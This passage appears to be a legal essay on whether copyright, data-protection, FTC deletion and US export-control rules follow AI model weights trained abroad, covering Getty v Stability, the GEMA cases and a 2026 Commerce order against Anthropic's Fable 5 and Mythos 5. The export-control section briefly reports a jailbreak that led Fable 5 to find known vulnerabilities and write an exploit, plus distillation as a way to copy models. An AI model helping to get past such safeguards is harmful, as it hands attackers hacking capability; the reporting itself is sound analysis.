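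Copyright is hard to enforce against models trained abroad because it is territorial. English law governs copying in England, so a photographer whose picture a company copied in Texas normally has to rely on American law. To get around this, the photographer could argue for an artifact rule, under which the finished weights contain a copy of the picture and anyone who copies the file in England also copies the picture. Or the photographer could argue for a process rule enforced at the border, under which unlawful copying in training makes the weights unlawful too, even if no picture remains in them. In November 2025 a London court rejected the second argument, and a week later a Munich court accepted the first.

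### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on millions of its photographs without permission. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It therefore dropped its training claim and a related database claim. Getty also dropped a claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports. The judge later required the order to record that the court had never ruled on the training claim (Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*).

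What remained was a claim about the finished model. UK copyright law prohibits importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", and it also restricts possessing or dealing in one. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI the key intellectual property issues* explains that an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The obvious targets are goods such as pirate records pressed abroad. Getty applied the provision to the weights:

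1. The weights are an article, and Stability imported them by offering them for download in the UK.
2. Stability copied Getty's photographs in the course of making the weights.
3. That copying would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, even if they contain no photographs.

The last step was essential because Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures.

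The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an article can be intangible, since a narrower reading would have left rightsholders unprotected when people traded copies electronically. But she rejected the claim that the weights were an infringing copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that the import rules deal with what people do with an infringing copy after somebody has made it, so there has to be a copy. Getty relied on a 2004 case in which a games console's memory chip had counted as an infringing copy while it briefly held part of a game. The judge replied that the weights had never held a copy, even briefly. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

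Importing a model trained abroad is therefore not an infringement of this kind in the UK, provided its weights store no copy of the work in question (Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*). A claimant who can show that the weights contain a particular picture could still have a case.

If Getty had won, the UK would have had something close to the American shrimp law, with market access depending on how a foreigner made the product. Oddly, though, a developer would have been liable for publishing its weights but not for keeping the same weights on a server abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability imported the weights only for the downloadable version of the model. The web version ran on servers outside the UK, so Stability could presumably have kept offering it. A British design studio running a downloaded copy could also have been liable once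 it had reason to believe the copy was infringing. A home user would not have been, because the import rule exempts private and domestic use and the possession rule covers only businesses.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the model was itself copying, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025).

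When a song's lyrics appear many times in the training data, training can push the probability that the model gives each correct next token towards 100%. The judgment describes values that were often close to this, as quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. For a lyric of n tokens, if the model gives each correct token the probability p, the chance of producing the whole lyric is:

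p^n

Suppose the lyric has 200 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 20% probability, the chance of reproducing the whole lyric is 0.2^200, or about 10^−140. At 99% per token, it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Knowing German and how songs usually rhyme can't explain a difference that large, so a model that recites the lyric on request must contain it in some form.

OpenAI argued that its models held only what they had learned from the training data as a whole. According to CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters; it was enough that the model could reproduce them recognisably.

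OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved that right. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied the exception to the copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but not to lyrics that remain in the model, since those no longer serve analysis.

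Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook a by-product of training for copying, which stretches the concept of reproduction too far and undermines the mining exception. But copyright infringement doesn't usually depend on an intent to copy, so it matters little that developers rarely want a model to memorise lyrics. A listener who gets the full lyric from a chatbot also doesn't need to buy the songbook.

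### How far the two courts disagree

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because both courts looked for a copy in the weights. In Munich, GEMA had the model's answers as evidence of one. In London, Getty had accepted that the weights contained no copy and argued that its claim didn't require one, so the English judge did not have to decide how to treat a model that reliably reproduces a particular photograph.

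Her general description of the weights as nothing more than learned patterns is harder to reconcile with the Munich ruling. It describes most of what happens in training well. The early versions of Stable Diffusion were files of about 4 gigabytes, and Stability trained them on roughly 2 billion images, which leaves about two bytes per image. Even a small thumbnail needs a few thousand. But in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in the training data, generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, and recovered about a hundred near-copies. Stable Diffusion had therefore memorised a few images, although the vast majority left no recoverable trace.

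On the Munich court's reasoning, unlawful copying follows the weights only for the works the model has memorised. The weights may well contain the lyrics of a hit song found on thousands of websites, but probably not a photograph that appeared online once, even if the developer copied both without permission. The rule is therefore a poor way to police training as a whole. But it works wherever the training happened, because a rightsholder can prove memorisation by prompting the finished model and needs no records from the developer.

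### Suno and training in the United States

The same Munich chamber extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026. Suno, an American company, had trained a music generator on millions of recordings that it took from YouTube by getting around a download restriction. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", according to Conventus Law. GEMA's prompts gave the generator only each song's lyrics, title and style. Since the same words can be set to different tunes, the court concluded that a matching melody must have come from the model.

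Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only six works, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in training. It compared the weights to an MP3, which leaves out detail that listeners don't notice but is still a copy of the song. GEMA's evidence was weaker than in the lyrics case because it had to repeat some prompts, one of them 176 times, but the court thought a single matching output for each work was enough.

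The court could treat the memorised songs as copies made in Germany because Suno's model was on servers there. Moving the servers abroad might remove that ground, but the court found a separate infringement in offering the German public a model that outputs memorised songs in response to simple prompts. Such a model would therefore still be covered if it were hosted abroad and offered to users in Germany.

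The chamber also ruled on the training in the United States, applying American rather than German copyright law. It rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, partly because the songs reappeared in the outputs and partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection. Few claimants could bring such a claim, since it depends on a German jurisdiction rule for collecting societies and requires at least one infringement in Germany. It is also unclear whether an American court would enforce the judgment.

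In its broadest statement, the court held that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works in the EU at all. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer, at a hearing in another case before the EU's Court of Justice, acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out memorisation. Together, these would mean that practically anyone training a large model on protected works in the EU needed licences for them.

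### The appeals and the EU's Court of Justice

The other case, *Like Company v Google*, is the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. In it, a Hungarian news publisher complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published an opinion on 3 November 2026 that takes a much more permissive view than the Munich court's. Szpunar writes that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)). The developer must have lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites and shadow libraries (Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*).

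The judges may decide the case without ruling on any of this. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises them to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He suggests focusing on how the chatbot retrieves news articles live and reuses their wording in its answers, which can infringe the publisher's rights whatever the weights contain. He also considers training outside the EU and the status of the finished model, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

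The national cases are also unfinished. Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (2025) reports that the English judge let Getty appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI decided to appeal in Munich, and that appeal looks likely to focus on memorisation (MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). Suno can appeal too. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has a separate case pending on the mining exception. No higher court seems to have decided whether weights can contain a copy.

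### Copies on other people's servers

If the Munich court is right, publishing the weights multiplies the infringement. A company in Cologne that downloads a model with memorised lyrics copies those lyrics onto its own server, even if it uses the model only to sort invoices. Germany's exception for private copies might protect someone who downloads the model at home, but not if the source is obviously unlawful.

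The court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still expects them to prevent further infringements. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests filters, licences and retraining as ways to comply. A filter on a hosted model stops users from seeing the lyrics, but the copy in the weights remains. A filter does even less for published weights, because the person running the model can leave it out. The developer could instead license the songs or retrain the model without them, but retraining only helps where people replace the old file.

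One useful option for rightsholders against published weights would be to notify the sites that host them. Under EU law, a site that hosts other people's files can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a file is illegal and doesn't remove it. GEMA could therefore send Hugging Face a notice about a particular model and its unchanged copies. GEMA would have to test each derivative separately, since further training can weaken the memorisation of a text or leave it intact.

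### The copyright policy in the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers, even open-source ones, to have a copyright policy. The policy must identify and respect the reservations that rightsholders make under the text and data mining exception, for example in a website's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The recital says this is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. Suppose a French newspaper reserves its rights and a company in Texas trains a model there on the paper's articles anyway. American fair use might permit this, but according to the recital, the company would still breach its duty under the AI Act if it offered the model in France.

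Critics, including the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, object that this extends EU copyright beyond its territory. The newspaper's reservation limits an exception to EU copyright. If EU copyright never applied to the copying in Texas, there is no exception to limit, and a company can "comply with EU copyright law" there without doing anything. The critics also point out that Article 53 itself does not mention training abroad. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital has no binding force of its own and can't contradict the provisions it introduces. A practical objection is that if every large market attached its own copyright rules to imported models, developers would have to follow the strictest of them everywhere. Japan, for example, allows training on protected works much more freely than the EU does.

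Supporters reply that the duty is a condition of selling in the EU. It does not make the copying in Texas an infringement or give the newspaper a right to damages. The American rules on pork and shrimp worked similarly. Supporters can also argue that Article 53 would achieve little if it covered only training inside the EU, since developers train most of the largest models elsewhere.

The supporters are probably right that the EU could impose such a condition. It is less clear that the EU has done so, because the wording that would settle the matter is in the recital, not the article. The Court of Justice will eventually have to decide, most likely when a developer challenges a fine.

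Even on the broad reading, the duty does not follow the weights. The AI Office checks whether a developer has a policy and carries it out, but Recital 108 says it should not check the training data work by work. If Z.ai ignored the French newspaper's reservation, the Commission could act against Z.ai, but a company in Lyon that runs GLM-5 would not have breached any copyright-policy duty. For models on the market before August 2025, the Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain the model or make it "unlearn" works where that is impossible or disproportionate.

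Having a policy is no defence to a copyright claim either. In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court rejected Suno's argument that following the AI Act justified its use of the songs. The court held that the AI Act and copyright law are separate, and noted that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers is also expressly separate from copyright law.

### When a model contains personal data

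Data protection law raises a similar question about what remains in the weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If someone trained a model unlawfully on such data but none of it remains in the weights, people can use the model without processing the data again.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so unlawful training does not by itself make a model unlawful to use. The London court later took roughly the same position on copyright. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed with Hamburg in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

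A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice would not qualify, because its purpose is to reproduce information about that person.

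A developer can support its claim with evidence that it removed personal data before training or used methods that limit how much any one record can affect the parameters. It should also test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Access to the model also matters, which makes the tests harder for open-weight models. A company can limit how many questions customers ask a hosted model and block answers that contain home addresses. People with the weights can ask as many questions as their chips allow, examine the parameters and remove any filter. Attacks also improve over time, so a model that seemed anonymous when its developer published it may not two years later.

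### Using an unlawfully trained model

The Board then considers three situations in which a developer broke the GDPR during training:

| Who uses the model | Is personal data still in it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | yes | depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes |
| Another company | yes | that company must make an appropriate check of how the model was developed |
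| The developer or anyone else | no, the developer made it anonymous first | none on later use of the model |

A start-up in Lyon that downloads GLM-5 to answer customers' emails would be in the second row if the model contained personal data. The Board expects such a company to check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people concerned. Since Z.ai has not disclosed its training data, the start-up could learn little beyond whether anyone had already ruled against Z.ai. The Board doesn't say that every gap in the record makes a model unusable, so the outcome would depend largely on how strict the French authority chose to be.

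This approach still works fairly well if training moves abroad, because the start-up has to follow the GDPR wherever Z.ai trained the model. The developer is harder to reach. The GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU, and others if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order targeted DeepSeek's chatbot service and could not stop Italians from running downloaded weights, which send no data to DeepSeek. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who runs the model at home for private purposes has no duties under it.

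The Board lists penalties ranging from a fine to an order to erase the model. It treats erasing the whole model as a last resort, for cases where the unlawfully used data cannot be removed, and the order must be proportionate.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further and ordered companies to delete models whether or not they still contain any of the data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that collected data from Facebook users under false pretences, covered algorithms derived even partly from that data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, it had to delete any face recognition models developed with users'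 photos. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in 2022, and from Amazon's doorbell company Ring over customers' videos in 2023.

These orders treat wrongdoing in training as tainting the product, an argument the London court did not accept from Getty. The FTC reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained illegally. If a company could delete the photos and keep the model, it would lose very little.

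That reasoning is easiest to accept when the unlawful data makes up most of what the model learned from. In a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a dataset of 150 million tokens is a thousandth of one percent, yet an order covering anything derived "in part" from that dataset would require destroying the whole model. Everalbum, WW and Ring all settled, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate. When Anthropic settled with authors who had sued it over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

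Like an EU recall, a deletion order can take a hosted model out of use but does not bind third parties who have already downloaded published weights. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, also over face recognition, required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid could identify the businesses it had dealt with. The developer of an open-weight model usually knows how many times it was downloaded but not by whom. Most recipients would also be free to ignore a deletion request, so the company that trained the model could become the only one barred from using it.

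Derivatives would be even harder to act against. If another company had already fine-tuned the weights and was selling the result, the FTC would probably need a separate case against that company, based on its own unfair or deceptive conduct. Using a free model that somebody else had trained unlawfully might not be enough, unless the company knew about the order and hid the model's origin from its customers.

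## US export controls on models: the 2025 rule and the June 2026 order

Export law lets the US government require a licence before anyone sends an item abroad, because of what a foreigner might do with it. Unlike an FTC order to delete a model, this doesn't depend on the company having done something wrong. The government has tried to use this power on AI models twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the largest closed models to the list of controlled technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, who had only used them over the internet.

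### Entry 4E091

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, which covers items that may need an export licence. BIS wrote that the entry was for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

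The entry covered the parameters of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used after pre-training, according to the National Law Review. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Biden's 2023 reporting order used the same threshold but required a company to describe its training, while the rule limited where the company could send the finished weights.

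A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally approve exports to a group of close allies and refuse the rest. An exception let developers send weights without a licence to companies in allied countries whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also in allied countries. A German company in Frankfurt could therefore receive a controlled model's weights without a licence, but sending them to the Frankfurt branch of a Chinese company still required one.

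Models whose weights were already published were exempt. So was any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since there is little point in blocking the export of a model when foreigners can download a better one free. The controls would therefore have loosened as open models improved. If power meant training compute, the second exemption would have had no effect until somebody published a model above the 10^26 threshold. Models like Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-5 are estimated to fall below it.

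BIS also extended the rule to weights made abroad. The United States already controlled foreign-made chips under the "foreign direct product" principle, because their makers used American technology. The Diffusion Rule applied the principle to weights trained on those chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*. If a Malaysian developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Indonesia.

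As written, this deals with relocation better than most rules on models do. To enforce it, however, BIS would have had to learn of a file transfer between two foreign companies and then find a way to punish them, most likely by cutting off their supply of chips.

Enforcing the rule through cloud companies was more practical. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated it as a "red flag" when a cloud company helped train a model above the threshold for a customer based outside the allied countries. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If the customer then exported them without a licence, the company risked being treated as an accomplice.

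### Repealed or only ignored

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department issued a press release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission" and told its staff not to enforce the rule. Many accounts treat this as the end of the rule, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which both say the Trump administration rescinded it.

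The official record shows that Commerce had not yet rescinded the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the question at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the web version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it had been repealed. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

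BIS sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026 that was meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came in November 2026, as part of the chip rule on remote access. Entry 4E091 was therefore law for about 22 months, and BIS never enforced it.

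### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that used it to defend their software.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes, for example, an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. Anthropic had no reliable way to check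 users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that night.

The letter did not explain the danger. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The other company was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Reddie says that Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's finding about Fable 5 (*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

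Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

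Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government did not publish any evidence against them. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its technical evaluations and asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On the public evidence, the order looks out of proportion to this jailbreak. Officials may have worried more about later jailbreaks, since anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

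Commerce lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had first assessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with someone else. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

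In return, the government got changes to the finished product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The order concerned the nationality of users, but the agreement that ended it covered safeguards and testing and added no new duties on training.

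Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but Commerce also obtained the fix it had reportedly asked for before sending the letter, so the episode doesn't show that the pressure failed.

The shutdown was quick and complete because Anthropic controlled every working copy its customers used. If it had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later could not have recovered them.

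### Whether a prompt is an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives text and the weights stay on the server. It is far from clear that this is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to cover merely using the technology.

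Lutnick's letter invoked two kinds of export under US law. An ordinary export means sending an item out of the country. A "deemed export" means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as sending it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and any use of the model.

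Export control law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who can open the file, including some of the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

Outputs do reach the user, and export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave somebody working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer might need a licence. This seems a reasonable basis for a narrow order, but the letter named the two models without identifying any kind of output or controlled item. To justify the order on this basis, Commerce would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a ban on all foreign use would stop dangerous answers from reaching foreign users,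 which was what the two sides disagreed about.

There are more objections to the theory that use alone is an export. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use.

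Commerce's best reply is that access to Fable 5's answers begins to look like access to the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of them, a method called distillation. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and others of copying its models' capabilities this way. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

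The analogy is legally sound, though distillation is probably a more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reconstruction is to copy a program. Distillation requires a great many systematic questions, so the risk would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, or identity checks on large customers. It is a weak reason to block ordinary use abroad, such as someone in Toronto asking for help with a spreadsheet.

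Reddie argues more broadly that people abroad can now get access to a capability even when the technology stays in its home country, and that a system built to control things may not be able to govern capabilities. That argument is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already covered access in June.

The provisions cited in the letter had problems of their own:

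- Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses and users connected with a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not identify a military-intelligence use.
- The same section lets BIS privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says that such letters are fairly common for chips but usually concern specific counterparties, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.
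- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with it.

Commerce could also have used entry 4E091. Harvard Law Review dismisses this option because it assumes that the entry no longer existed, but GAO's decision shows that it was still in the regulations. Using it would have meant enforcing a rule that the administration had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It would also not have solved the main problem, because the entry controlled parameters, which Anthropic's customers did not receive.

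Sanctions law is better suited to services, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using those powers to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

The objections are stronger than the arguments for Commerce, so ordinary use of a hosted model was probably not an export under the law as it stood in June. No court seems to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion also relied on the protection for informational materials.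 Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left little for a judge to cancel.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill covers remote access only to controlled items, and there has been no general entry for model weights since the November repeal. Commerce would still have to write a new entry or name models individually, as it did in June.

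The November chip rule avoided a similar gap by controlling the movement of chips according to who would rent them. That approach would work for a model only if the developer copied the weights to a data centre abroad, because serving a model from a data centre in Virginia involves no shipment to control.

### Why publishing takes weights out of the rules

Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes "published" technology and software, meaning material that the public can get and is free to pass on. Weights that anyone may download and share generally qualify. The exclusion is much older than language models, and Harvard Law Review traces it to constitutional protection for free access to information. Reddie also gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a file's distribution once it is public.

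Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion for Fable 5 because the software had spread so widely. That argument seems weak, because none of the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could obtain a copy of it.

| How a foreigner gets the model | Entry 4E091 (never enforced) | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy of the weights | licence needed at 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions | licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
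| Use over the internet | not covered | licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Download of published weights | not covered | did not arise, since Anthropic had published neither |

Under the 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one Indian company, and BIS would probably have refused it. Oddly, the same developer could have published the weights for everyone, including that company, without a licence. China's draft catalogue has a similar quirk, but it would at least give officials notice of the release.

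BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make a gun. Those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, although a file of 744 billion numbers that nobody can read is harder to defend as speech. An exception might stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it would have little effect on a developer in Beijing and none on copies that people already have.

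Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The controls most likely to work apply before publication or to something other than the weights. The government can restrict private transfers of weights that are still secret, and it can restrict the chips that developers need to train the next model or run a large service. If Congress gives it clear authority, it could also limit the bulk access to closed models that makes distillation possible.

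### GLM-5.2 arrives the next day

On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. CAISI dates the release to 16 June, possibly because the weights followed the launch by a few days. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Z.ai advertised borderless access. They add that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day after Z.ai's release, and that the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. They consider all three to be responses to the American order.

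Z.ai could not have trained and tested GLM-5.2 overnight, so it must have had the model nearly ready before the news. At most, the company chose the release date and slogan to suit the news, which is believable.

GLM-5.2 was also not an equal replacement for what Anthropic had withdrawn, since it was well behind the best closed models at hacking in American and British government tests. A control on the strongest closed model could therefore keep some capabilities from foreign attackers for a few months. Kimi K2.7 is better evidence against the June order than GLM-5.2, because Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could already do what the reported jailbreak had made Fable 5 do.

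GLM-5.2 shows that these controls have little effect on a Chinese open-weight model. The order applied to two products of one American company, and Entry 4E091 excluded published weights, so it would not have covered GLM-5.2 even if BIS had enforced it. Chip controls had not prevented the training either. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

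It is harder to say whether the order drove customers to Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain much of it. But the shutdown gave foreign businesses a new reason to want their own copy of a model's weights. A company that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight and had to wait until Washington relented, whereas one running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would have kept working. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce", which is unlikely to reassure a foreign customer choosing between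 the two models.

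## US bills against Chinese models: rules that follow a model's ancestry

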